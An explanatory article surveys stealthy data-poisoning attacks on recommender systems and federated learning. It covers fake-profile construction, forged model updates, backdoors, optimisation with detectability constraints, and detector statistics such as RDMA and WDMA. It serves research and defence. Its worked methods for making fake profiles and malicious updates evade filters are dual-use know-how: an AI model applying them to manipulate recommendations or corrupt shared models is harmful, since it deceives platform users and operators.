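# Stealthy data poisoning of recommender systems and federated learning: how attacks are constrained to avoid detection

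## How recommender systems and federated learning are poisoned

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through the material it learns from. The attacker takes part as an ordinary user, without breaking into the operator's servers, and makes contributions that shift the finished model towards a result they want. Recommender systems and federated learning are unusually open to this. A recommender system, which picks films, products or songs for each visitor to a site, learns from ratings and clicks that anyone with an account can supply. In federated learning, many phones or organisations train one shared model without handing over their data, and a central server has to combine whatever model changes they send back.

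Crude attacks on recommender systems or federated learning are easy to spot. An account that only gives five stars to one obscure product looks odd, as does a model update a hundred times larger than the others. Researchers have therefore put much of their effort into designing attacks whose contributions resemble honest ones, and measuring how much these attacks can still achieve.

### Ratings and fake profiles

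Most recommenders that researchers attack use collaborative filtering, which predicts a user's taste from the behaviour of other users rather than from descriptions of the items. The data form a matrix with one row per user and one column per item. Users rate only a small fraction of the items, so nearly all the cells are empty, and the recommender predicts the missing values.

The standard method is matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explained for a general technical readership, drawing on their winning entries in the Netflix Prize. Each user $u$ gets a short list of numbers $p_u$ and each item $i$ a list $q_i$ of the same length, typically 20 to 100 entries. The predicted rating is their dot product: multiply matching entries and add up. Training looks for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings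 $r_{ui}$:

$$\min_{p,q}\sum_{(u,i)\ \text{known}}\left(r_{ui}-q_i^{\top}p_u\right)^2+\lambda\left(\lVert q_i\rVert^2+\lVert p_u\rVert^2\right)$$

The term with $\lambda$ penalises large numbers, so that the model does not simply memorise a handful of ratings.

One number per user and per film is enough to show how this works and how it goes wrong. In this invented example, Ben and Carla have not yet seen film C:

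| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Carla | 2 | 4 | ? |
| Two fake profiles, each | 4 | 2 | 5 |

This example first leaves out the fake profiles and writes each rating as its distance from three stars. If Ana and Ben get the number +1, Carla −1, film A +1 and film B −1, multiplying each person's number by each film's reproduces the first two columns exactly. Film C's only honest rating is Ana's −1, so its best-fitting number is −1. The model therefore predicts that Ben would give film C two stars and Carla would give it four.

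The attacker then adds the two fake profiles, which rate A and B just as Ben does and so also get the number +1. If the users' numbers stay fixed and $\lambda$ is left out, the best number for film C is the mean of its three ratings, (−1 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 1. Ben's prediction rises to four stars and Carla's drops to two.

Film C is the target item, and A and B are filler items. The fillers make the fake accounts look real and also determine which users' recommendations change. If the fake profiles had copied Carla's tastes, the same five-star ratings would have lowered Ben's predicted rating to about 1.3 stars.

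Real models add a few terms, such as the offsets that Koren and colleagues include for each item and each user. In their example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, *Titanic* is rated 0.5 above average, and a critical user called Joe rates films 0.3 below average, so the first estimate of Joe's rating is 3.9. Fake five-star ratings also raise the item's offset, which raises its predicted rating for every user, whatever their taste. Many platforms have no star ratings and learn from purchases or browsing instead, so a fake profile there is a list of interactions.

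### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning for data that people might not want to upload, such as everything they type on a phone keyboard. Their algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current model $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model for a few passes over its own $n_k$ examples and sends back the result, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which clients with more data count for more:

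$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the chosen clients hold. A client's update is the difference between what it received and what it returns, and the aggregation rule is the formula the server uses to combine updates. The simplest rule is plain averaging. A robust rule limits the influence of outliers.

The main difficulty with stealthy attacks on federated learning is that an update large enough to redirect the model is easy to notice, while one of ordinary size may have little effect. Suppose ten clients hold equal amounts of data, and nine honest ones each propose raising a parameter by 0.1. To make the average −0.1, the tenth has to send −1.9, which is nineteen times the size of any other update. If it sends −0.1 instead, the average is still +0.08, and the attack barely slows training.

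A dishonest client can poison its data, for instance by relabelling its examples, and then train as instructed. It can also skip the training and forge the update, sending whatever numbers it likes. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) treats forged updates as a new kind of poisoning that federated learning introduces, in addition to the older data poisoning. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, use a simple example to explain why forging is stronger. The slope of max(x, y) with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no data can make honest training produce a slope of 50, but a client that forges its update can send 50 anyway.

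They also compared poisoned data with forged updates under plain averaging. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, poisoned data at 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%, while forged updates from 0.01% of clients lowered it to 73.4%. The gap was narrower on the image set CIFAR10, where accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with poisoned data and to 82.9% with forged updates. But forging updates requires control of the device's software, whereas poisoning data requires only control of what the device records, so an attacker can probably poison data on more devices.

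A fake profile is poisoned data in this sense. It stays in the training set and affects the model each time the platform retrains, until somebody deletes it. A malicious update, by contrast, enters one round, and honest clients may undo its effect in later rounds, which is why many federated attackers poison repeatedly.

### What attackers want and what they know

Some attackers want to make recommendations worse for everyone, or to make a model less accurate overall. Researchers call this an untargeted or availability attack, and in federated learning often a Byzantine attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that it can go unnoticed for a long time. An operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy cannot know that it would have reached 85% without the attack.

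In recommender systems, the more common goal is to promote or demote a particular item. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, write that such attacks typically come from individual vendors, and attacks meant to do general damage come from the platform's competitors. Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, combined the two goals by giving each a weight, and pointed out that a negative weight on general damage describes an attacker who wants to promote one item without changing the other recommendations.

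The corresponding targeted attack in federated learning is often a backdoor, which makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer when a trigger is present but behave normally on ordinary inputs. In *SoK*, a systematic benchmark of federated attacks and defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) mention a self-driving car that reads a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed-limit sign. The trigger may also be a naturally occurring feature, such as stripes in the background of a photograph of a car.

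The attacker's assumed knowledge varies widely between papers. Li and colleagues assume full knowledge of the recommender's algorithm, settings and data. They concede that this looks extreme but defend it as a way to measure the worst case. Real platforms are closer to black boxes, and attackers who lack access often train a surrogate recommender on whatever data they can collect, then optimise their attack against it.

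Federated clients start from a better position, because the server sends them the current model whenever it selects them. They do not normally see other clients' updates, although several well-known attacks assume they do. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that an attacker who waits to see the honest updates has to wait for the slowest honest client, and may then miss the deadline for submitting its own.

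The attack sizes used in experiments deserve the same suspicion. Attack size is the number of fake profiles relative to honest users, or the share of all clients that are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that untargeted attacks were tested with 20% to 50% of clients malicious. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean controlling 250 million phones. They estimate that in systems with thousands of clients or more, an attacker could realistically poison the data of at most about 0.1% of clients, or forge the updates of about 0.01%. These estimates rest on surveys and discussions with practitioners, not on observed attacks, but even if they were ten times too low, the true limits would still be far below the shares usually tested.

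### The optimisation that attacks share

Early attackers filled in fake profiles by rule of thumb. Li and colleagues instead posed the choice as an optimisation problem with another one nested inside it, and Wang and colleagues use the same form to define poisoning of recommenders in general. Write $D$ for the honest data, $D_M$ for the malicious data and $\theta$ for the model's parameters:

$$\max_{D_M\in\mathcal{F}}\; G\big(\theta^{*}(D_M)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^{*}(D_M)=\arg\min_{\theta}\;L(\theta;\,D\cup D_M)$$

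In the inner problem, on the right, the victim trains as usual, choosing the parameters with the lowest error $L$ on all the data, unaware that some of it is malicious. In the outer problem, the attacker searches the set $\mathcal{F}$ of contributions they can make for the one that leads the victim's training to the model with the greatest gain $G$. For promotion, $G$ could be the target item's predicted rating summed over all real users. For general damage, Li and colleagues use the total squared change in predictions for items that users have not rated.

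This is hard because the attacker has to work out how the trained model would shift in response to each fake rating. Li and colleagues train the model on the current fake profiles, estimate which direction of change in each fake rating would increase the gain, take a small step in that direction, and repeat. In their set-up, $\mathcal{F}$ caps the number of fake profiles, the number of items each one rates and the size of each rating. These caps do not make a profile look real, so a stealthy attack also needs either a tighter $\mathcal{F}$ or a term in $G$ that penalises conspicuous profiles.

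The federated version is usually shorter-sighted. In the formulation that Shejwalkar and colleagues adopt from earlier work, the attacker looks one round ahead and chooses the update $\nabla'$ that drives the server's aggregate furthest from the honest average:

$$\max_{\nabla'}\;\big\lVert f_{\text{avg}}(\text{honest updates})-f_{\text{agr}}(\nabla',\ \text{honest updates})\big\rVert$$

Here $f_{\text{avg}}$ is the plain average and $f_{\text{agr}}$ is the server's aggregation rule. The problem now contains one application of that rule instead of the victim's full training run, so solving it takes far less computation. However, distance is only a proxy for harm, because an aggregate can move a long way in a direction that hardly affects accuracy.

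### What each defender can inspect

A recommender platform stores every rating in each account's profile, so its staff can compare the profile with all others and delete the account before the next training run. They can find any statistical difference between fake and real profiles if they think of the right test.

A federated server receives model updates but not the data used to compute them. Its operator can measure an update's size or direction, but cannot inspect the data to find out why the update is unusual. Many honest updates are unusual because the data on one person's phone is not a representative sample of all users' data. Researchers call such data heterogeneous, or non-IID. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that a server that discards updates far from the median may exclude legitimate users with uncommon data.

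Under secure aggregation the operator loses even the individual updates. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, designed the method because updates can leak private information, such as which words a person has typed. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds to its value and the other subtracts. Take three clients with the values 3, 5 and 2, working with remainders after division by 100, and let the shared numbers be 40 for clients one and two, 25 for one and three, and 70 for two and three. The clients send

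- 3 + 40 + 25 = 68
- 5 − 40 + 70 = 35
- 2 − 25 − 70 = −93, which leaves 7

The server adds 68, 35 and 7 to get 110, then keeps the remainder after dividing by 100, which is 10, the true sum. Each message looks random on its own. The full protocol adds a second layer of masks and a recovery step so that up to a third of the clients can drop out. Bonawitz and colleagues assume throughout that clients follow the protocol honestly, but the masks hide malicious values just as they hide private ones. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that this makes it impossible to screen incoming updates.

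That may be a little too strong. Nguyen and Thai (2022), in *Preserving Privacy and Security in Federated Learning*, propose that clients run the check themselves and send a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that the update passed without revealing anything else about it. Also, not every system hides its updates. Of the nine industrial platforms that Chen and colleagues compare, four list secure aggregation, though three of the other five offer encryption or joint-computation methods that can serve the same purpose.

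### How researchers measure success

The usual measure of a promotion attack's success is the hit ratio (HR@K), the share of real users whose top K recommendations include the target item. If an attack increases the number of users with a film in their top ten from 50 to 400 out of 10,000, HR@10 rises from 0.5% to 4%. The starting value matters because a popular item has a high hit ratio even without an attack.

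To measure general damage, researchers report the model's loss of accuracy or, for ratings, its prediction error. This is commonly the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between predicted and true ratings. Prediction error and hit ratio don't always change together. A small change in predicted ratings can lift an item from eleventh place to tenth, while a large change at the bottom of the list doesn't affect what users see.

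A backdoor's success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's chosen answer, excluding inputs for which that answer is correct. The rate means little without the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a visible drop in that accuracy reveals the attack. Chen and colleagues add that the success rate in the final round can be misleading, because under realistic conditions the effect of many attacks fluctuates from round to round.

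A detector is evaluated by its true-positive rate, the share of malicious profiles or updates it flags, and its false-positive rate, the share of honest ones it flags by mistake. Because attackers are few, even a seemingly low false-positive rate can mean that most of the flagged profiles or updates are honest. Suppose a platform has 10,000 real users and 100 fake profiles, and its detector has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 90 fake profiles and 500 real users, so about 85% of the accounts it flags are honest.

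## How a limit on detectability is written into an attack

In the optimisation problem above, an attacker can write a limit on detectability into either the set $\mathcal{F}$ of contributions they allow themselves or the gain $G$ they try to maximise. The limit they choose depends on what they want to hide.

To hide the contribution, the attacker makes the fake profiles or malicious updates resemble honest ones. If $d$ is some measure of the difference between malicious and honest data, the problem becomes

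$$\max_{D_M}\;G\big(\theta^{*}(D_M)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(D_M,D)\le\varepsilon$$

To hide the effect, the attacker needs a finished model that behaves normally apart from the intended change. This condition applies to the trained model, whatever the malicious data look like:

$$\big|\,\text{acc}(\theta^{*}(D_M))-\text{acc}(\theta^{*}(\varnothing))\,\big|\le\delta$$

Here acc is overall accuracy and $\varnothing$ means no malicious data. A backdoor attack needs this property, and so does a vendor's attack that promotes one item while disturbing the other recommendations as little as possible, which Li and colleagues call leaving a "light trace".

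An attack can barely affect a system's overall performance and still use inputs that are easy to detect, or the reverse. For example, a hundred identical accounts that all give five stars to one obscure film barely change the recommender's overall error, but anyone comparing accounts would notice them. In federated learning, malicious updates can pass every check on the server and still lower the model's accuracy. An untargeted attacker can never fully hide this effect, because the aim is to lower accuracy.

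Some researchers test for stealth only after the attack is finished. *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers* (2023), a paper on models that label network traffic, describes such a test, using an anomaly detector trained on a clean tenth of the training data. The detector had difficulty telling the poisoned points from clean ones. This kind of test shows whether one detector catches one attack, but measuring how much effect the attacker gives up to stay hidden requires comparing the same attack with and without a stealth constraint.

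### Ten dishonest clients in a hundred

Suppose 100 clients each send the server one number, and the server averages them. The 90 honest values have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The other ten clients are malicious and try to make the average as low as possible. The server is given the honest mean and standard deviation, and rejects any value more than two standard deviations from the mean, so it accepts values from 0.0 to 2.0.

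| Honest standard deviation | Each malicious client sends | Server's check | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −99 | None | −9.0 |
| 0.5 | −99 | Rejects all ten | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | Accepts all ten | 0.9 |
| 2.0 | −3.0 | Accepts all ten | 0.6 |

The unconstrained attack is a hundred times stronger than the hidden one if nobody checks, and worthless if somebody does. For the hidden attack, the shift is the malicious share times the number of standard deviations allowed times the standard deviation: 0.1 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.1. When honest clients differ more, the same rule lets more harm through, which is why heterogeneous data help the attacker. (If honest values follow a normal distribution, the server also rejects about four of the 90 honest clients, which changes the hidden averages only slightly.)

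A real server has no direct access to the honest mean and has to estimate it from the values it receives. If it calculates the mean and standard deviation from all 100 values, the ten attackers can submit values as low as about −0.41. Their values pull the mean down to 0.86 and raise the standard deviation to 0.64, which puts −0.41 just inside the limit. The average falls by 0.14 instead of 0.10.

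With 20 malicious clients, the rule fails completely. If all 20 send the same number, it is always less than two standard deviations from the overall mean, however extreme it is, because moving it further away increases the standard deviation just as fast. Robust aggregation rules are meant to prevent this kind of failure, and some have proven bounds on how far attackers can still shift the result.

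### Caps, feasible sets and the defender's own rule

The server's limit in this example is a hard constraint: a value either satisfies it or doesn't. The simplest hard constraint is a cap. For $m$ real users, Li and colleagues allow

$$\mathcal{F}=\big\{D_M:\ \text{at most }\alpha m\text{ profiles},\ \text{at most }B\text{ ratings in each},\ |\text{rating}|\le\Lambda\big\}$$

with ratings centred on zero. The federated equivalent limits the length of the update, $\lVert\nabla'\rVert\le\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues list bounds of this kind among the common ways to evade detection. A cap on length rules out an update a hundred times larger than the rest but leaves its direction free.

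A feasible set is a more specific constraint. The attacker works out the set $S$ of individual contributions that would pass inspection and requires all the malicious data to come from it ($D_M\subseteq S$). The idea came from research on filters for spam, intrusions and other suspicious data.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector for network traffic that accepts a data point $x$ if it lies within a radius $r$ of the centre $c$ of past data:

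$$\lVert x-c\rVert\le r$$

The detector updates its centre with each point it accepts. To get a forbidden point accepted, an attacker sends a series of permitted points, each placed where the edge of the accepted region is closest to the forbidden one. If the detector bases its centre on a fixed number $n$ of points, each of these moves the centre by $r/n$, where $r$ is the region's radius. With $n=100$, moving the centre by five radii takes 500 points. If the detector instead keeps every point, $n$ grows and the steps shrink, so the same move takes about 14,700 points. These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Kloft and Laskov show that the attacker's total gain can have a strict upper limit if they control only part of the traffic, or if they must avoid causing too many false alarms. Avoiding false alarms helps hide the attack, because an operator would notice if the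 detector started rejecting ordinary visitors.

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, applied the same reasoning to data sanitisation, in which a defender deletes suspicious points and trains a classifier on the rest. They studied two filters. For a point $x$ with label $y$, where $\mu_y$ is the centre of its class and $\mu_{-y}$ the centre of the other class, the filters keep

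$$S_{\text{sphere}}:\ \lVert x-\mu_y\rVert\le r_y\qquad\qquad S_{\text{slab}}:\ \big|\langle x-\mu_y,\ \mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle\big|\le s_y$$

The sphere filter removes points far from their class centre in any direction. The slab filter measures that distance only along the line between the two centres, where a misplaced point harms the classifier most.

Steinhardt and colleagues then asked how much damage an attacker could do with points that all pass. For $n$ clean examples they approximate the worst case by

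$$\max_{D_M\subseteq S}\ \min_{\theta}\ \tfrac{1}{n}L(\theta;\,D\cup D_M)$$

This calculation is defensive because it approximately bounds every attack of a given size, including attacks nobody has thought of. It also produces a concrete attack that often comes close to the bound.

The results varied greatly with the data. On images of handwritten ones and sevens, and on photographs of dogs and fish, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the error above 4%, even when poisoned points amounted to 30% of the clean data. On film reviews, poisoned points amounting to 3% of the clean data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker many ways to make harmful points that pass the filter. The same is probably true of a recommender with thousands of items,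 although they did not test one.

All these results assumed that the defender knew the true class centres. When the filter estimated them from the poisoned data, the error on ones and sevens reached 40% at the 30% attack size, though the data remained safe up to about 5%. The attacker's points had moved the centres and tilted the slab, much as the malicious clients above moved the server's mean. Here the attacker's constraint is the defender's own acceptance rule, and the accepted set depends on the attack:

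$$D_M\subseteq S(D\cup D_M)$$

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, built attacks with this moving constraint against five filters, each of which deleted the most suspicious 5% of every class. None of the older attacks they tested got past the filters. Their own attacks did, and with 3% poisoned data they raised the classifier's error from 3% to 24% on spam and from 12% to 29% on the film reviews. They assumed the attacker knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test set and the training procedure, and they mostly studied two-class classifiers.

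A finding by Koh and colleagues is especially relevant to fake profiles. A common filter deletes any point that is far from its nearest neighbours, in this case from the fifth nearest. A small cluster of poisoned points easily passes this filter because each point's neighbours are the other poisoned points. Koh and colleagues conclude that filters designed to catch independent errors are poorly suited to coordinated attacks. A detector that examines groups might catch these points, since points that look ordinary individually can still form an unusual group.

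### Penalties, priors and learned discriminators

An attacker can also treat detectability as a cost. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) calls this a soft constraint: the attacker may break it, but pays in the objective. With $R$ for the risk of detection and $\lambda$ for its weight,

$$\max_{D_M}\;G\big(\theta^{*}(D_M)\big)-\lambda R(D_M)$$

In that paper, the risk falls when the defence catches fewer poisoned points. For some aggressive defences, it also falls when the defence discards more clean points, because an attacker can gain from making a filter throw away good data. A malicious client in federated learning can add a similar penalty to its training loss.

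A penalty does not guarantee that the server will accept the malicious updates. In the 100-client example, suppose each malicious client sends a value $d$ below the honest mean, so that together they lower the average by $0.1d$, and the penalty is $\lambda d^2$. The attacker's best choice is then $d=0.05/\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.05$, the clients send 0.0, exactly on the server's limit, but with $\lambda=0.02$ they send −1.5 and the server rejects all ten. The attacker has to guess the weight $\lambda$ or estimate it from knowledge of the detector.

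Work on false sensor readings uses a penalty with a firmer statistical basis. *Information Theoretic Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (2020) describes an attacker who wants the readings to reveal as little as possible about the true state of a system, while paying for a change in their distribution:

$$\min\; I(X;Y_A)+\lambda\,\text{KL}(P_{Y_A}\,\|\,P_Y)$$

$I$ is the information that the corrupted readings $Y_A$ carry about the state $X$. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much evidence an average observation provides that it came from one distribution and not the other. The best attack that adds normally distributed noise has a variance proportional to $1/\lambda$, so doubling $\lambda$, the weight on stealth, halves the variance. *Stealth Data Injection Attacks with Sparsity Constraints* (2022) explains that the divergence is penalized because shrinking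 it narrows the gap between a detector's alarm rate during an attack and its false alarm rate.

Li and colleagues express stealth as a prior, meaning a probability distribution that describes what honest users do. They draw the fake ratings $r_{ij}$ at random with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{i,j}\frac{(r_{ij}-\xi_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}+\beta\,G\Big)$$

where $\xi_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the mean and standard deviation of real users' ratings of item $j$. A small $\beta$ keeps the fakes close to honest behaviour, and a large one favours the attacker's gain. The sum works as a penalty that adjusts to each item. If a film averages 3.5 stars with a standard deviation of 0.5, a five-star rating adds 4.5 to the sum. If opinions on the film are divided and the standard deviation is 1.5, it adds only 0.5.

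Writing down an honest distribution by hand is difficult, so an attacker can train a classifier to learn the difference. This classifier, called a discriminator, gives each profile $x$ a probability $C(x)$ of being real. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{D_M}\;G\big(\theta^{*}(D_M)\big)+\lambda\sum_{x\in D_M}\log C(x)$$

and retrains the discriminator on real profiles and the latest fakes, alternating between the two. The logarithm makes an obvious fake very costly. The constraint is only as strict as the discriminator, which can overlook a difference that a platform's own detector would find.

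### How well any detector can do

Whatever form the constraint takes, a single number limits how well a detector can separate fake profiles from real ones. Let $P$ be the distribution of real profiles and $Q$ that of fakes, and suppose that a detector flags every profile in some set $A$. Its true-positive rate is $Q(A)$, the share of fakes that fall in the set, and its false-positive rate is $P(A)$. The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest such gap over all possible sets, so

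$$\text{true-positive rate}-\text{false-positive rate}=Q(A)-P(A)\le\max_{A'}\big|Q(A')-P(A')\big|=\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

If the distance is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of real users can catch at most 15% of the fakes. In the earlier example of 100 fake profiles among 10,000 real users, it would find at most 15 fakes instead of 90.

An attack can pass a particular check even when this total variation distance is large. The ten hidden clients in the earlier example all send exactly 0.0, which honest clients with continuously varying values would almost never do. The distance is therefore 1, the maximum, and a server that looked for repeated values could catch all ten.

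The ten clients could instead imitate the honest spread as well, drawing their values from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation of 0.5 but a mean of 0.9. The distance would fall to 0.08, but they would move the average by only 0.01, a tenth of the earlier shift.

However, small differences add up if the server can link the ten clients and pool their values. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is convenient here because for independent observations it simply adds. Pinsker's inequality converts the total into a limit on the distance between $n$ honest and $n$ malicious values:

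$$\text{TV}(P^n,Q^n)\le\sqrt{\tfrac{n}{2}\,\text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)}$$

For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is the squared difference in means divided by $2\sigma^2$, which gives 0.1² / 0.5 = 0.02 here.

| Malicious values pooled | Limit from Pinsker's inequality | Exact distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

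Ten clients could send a hundred values over ten rounds. With that many values, the inequality no longer guarantees that the attackers stay hidden, and the best test has a true-positive rate 68 percentage points above its false-positive rate. To stay as well hidden over 100 times as many values, the attackers would have to make each deviation ten times smaller, so their total deviation would grow only tenfold. The same square-root growth appears in covert radio. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012) shows that a sender hiding in background noise can transmit on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ bits in $n$ uses of the channel.

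Pooling requires knowing which clients belong together. If the server doesn't, the malicious values hide in the crowd: the average of all 100 moves by 0.01, while chance alone typically moves it by about 0.05. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, give a general limit for this situation. A detector sees $N$ training examples, which are equally likely to be all clean or to include a share $\gamma$ of malicious ones. Even if it knows both distributions exactly, its probability of error is at least

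$$\tfrac{1}{2}-\tfrac{\gamma N}{2}\,\text{TV}(P,Q)$$

With five malicious values expected and a distance of 0.08, the detector is wrong at least 30% of the time.

### Why an attack has to differ somewhere

Perfect imitation of clean data would make an attack undetectable but also pointless. With a share $\gamma$ of fakes, the training data follow the mixture $(1-\gamma)P+\gamma Q$. If $Q=P$, the mixture is just $P$, and the victim trains on more data of the same kind as before. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) makes a related claim, that no poisoned item can be statistically interchangeable with clean data, but leaves open some possible exceptions, such as correctly labelled poison that follows the clean distribution.

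The necessary difference can be very small, though. If an attacker copies 100 real profiles at random and adds a five-star rating for an obscure film to ten of them, the total variation distance between fake and real profiles is at most 0.1, and for the training data as a whole it is about 0.001. Yet if the film had 20 honest ratings averaging 3.0, its average rises to 3.67. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) gives the general result that if two distributions are a distance $\delta$ apart, an attacker who can alter about $\delta N$ of $N$ examples can make data from one look exactly like data from the other. A few fake profiles are therefore enough when only a few users' ratings separate a popular niche item from an unpopular one.

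The attacker therefore wants to confine the difference to statistics the detector doesn't check. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) ranks attacks by the statistics they disturb. The crudest attacks change the number of examples, and the next level changes the distribution of a single feature. A subtler attack changes how two features occur together while leaving the distribution of each intact. Suppose half of all users like film A, half like film C, and the two tastes are unrelated. An attacker adds fake users, half of whom like both films and half of whom like neither. Each film is still liked by half of all users, so a detector that checks films one at a time finds nothing unusual, but a collaborative filter learns to recommend C to fans of A.

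A defender could also check pairs of films, and the attacker could then move to groups of three. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the data can take infinitely many values, any detector that doesn't know the attack in advance does no better than random guessing on some combination of clean data and attack, even when clean and malicious examples differ greatly. For finite data, the number of training examples a detector needs grows with the number of possible values. A profile of 1,000 films, each unrated or rated from one to five stars, can take $6^{1000}$ values, a number with 779 digits. These results describe the worst case over all possible data, and real ratings have far more structure. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still succeed in specific settings if their designers assume something, explicitly or implicitly, about what the attacker will do.

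## Detecting fake profiles, and the first disguises against them

Early researchers on recommender systems assumed that attackers would build fake profiles in one of the few known ways, so they looked for the traces those methods leave. Williams (2006), in *Profile Injection Attack Detection for Securing Collaborative Recommender Systems*, describes the main attacks and tests many statistics for detecting them on MovieLens 100K, a public dataset of 100,000 film ratings by 943 users.

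Williams also gives a reason why catching only the known attacks might be enough. Those attacks work well because their designers reverse-engineered the recommender, so an attacker who departs from them to avoid detection should be less effective. That attacker would then need more fake profiles, which would make the attack easier to notice.

### Four ways to fill a profile

To promote a target item, a fake profile usually gives it the highest rating. The hand-designed attacks differ in what else they put in the profile:

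| Attack | Ratings of the filler items | Other items with top ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Scattered around the average of all ratings in the system | None |
| Average | Scattered around each item's own average | None |
| Bandwagon | Same as the random attack | A few items that nearly everyone has rated |
| Segment | The lowest possible rating | Items that the intended audience likes |

The random attack requires almost no knowledge, but Williams found it weak at promoting items. Its filler ratings don't depend on how much people like each film, so they hardly correlate with the films' average ratings.

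The average attack is stronger because a profile with ratings close to each film's average resembles many real users. But such a profile is also suspiciously regular, since few real users rate every film but one close to its average.

In the bandwagon attack, the attacker adds films that most users have rated, such as *Star Wars* and *Titanic*, to each fake profile. This has almost the same effect as the average attack, but the attacker doesn't need to know each film's average rating. However, all the fake profiles then contain five-star ratings for the same few films.

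A segment attack aims at likely buyers. In Williams's example, a children's fantasy writer wants to reach people who buy Harry Potter, not readers of programming manuals. The fake profiles contain only the highest and lowest ratings. With very few profiles, this attack influenced its audience as much as an average attack with a 5% attack size influenced users in general. At 5%, the target's predicted rating rose by about 1.4 stars, enough to lift a film from the overall average of 3.6 to the maximum.

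All four attacks choose their filler items at random from the catalogue. Real users mostly rate popular items, so a fake profile tends to contain too many obscure ones.

### Measuring one profile

Rating Deviation from Mean Agreement (RDMA), which Chirita and colleagues proposed in 2005, measures how far a user departs from the average opinion, giving more weight to items that few people have rated. If user $u$ has rated $N_u$ items, $\bar r_i$ is item $i$'s average rating and $c_i$ is the number of ratings it has, then

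$$\text{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{c_i}$$

Take three films, of which film 3 is an obscure target:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Number of ratings | 100 | 400 | 5 |
| Fake profile | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Honest user | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The fake profile matches the average exactly on the first two films and scores (0 + 0 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.20. The honest user differs from the average on all three but scores lower, at (1/100 + 1/400 + 1/5) / 3, or about 0.07. The rare film contributes all of the fake profile's score and most of the honest user's.

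Weighted Deviation from Mean Agreement (WDMA) divides by the square of the count instead, which makes popular items almost irrelevant:

$$\text{WDMA}_u=\frac{1}{N_u}\sum_{i}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{c_i^{2}}$$

Williams found this the most informative single feature. The fake profile scores 0.040 and the honest user 0.013.

These figures use the averages from before the attack, but a group of fakes can change those averages. If ten copies of the fake profile are added together, film 3 has 15 ratings and an average of 4. Each fake is now one star away from the average and has an RDMA of 0.022, while the honest user, also one star away, has an RDMA of 0.026. Williams saw something similar in the largest attacks, where the fakes changed the overall statistics so much that the fakes began to look normal.

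RDMA and WDMA also flag people with unusual tastes, particularly those who have rated few items. Williams therefore added features that look for the pattern of a specific attack. For the average attack, the detector assumes that one of the top-rated items, $t$, is the target, and calculates how closely the other ratings follow the averages:

$$\text{MeanVar}(t,u)=\frac{1}{N_u-1}\sum_{i\neq t}(r_{ui}-\bar r_i)^2$$

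It tries every top-rated item as $t$ and keeps the lowest result. With film 3 as the target, the fake profile scores 0, a perfect match. The honest user's only five-star rating is for film 2, so leaving that rating out gives a score of (1 + 1) / 2 = 1.

For bandwagon and segment attacks, the detector puts the items with the highest rating in a set $T$ and all other rated items in a set $F$, then compares their means:

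$$\text{FMTD}_u=\left|\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i\in T}r_{ui}-\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}r_{ui}\right|$$

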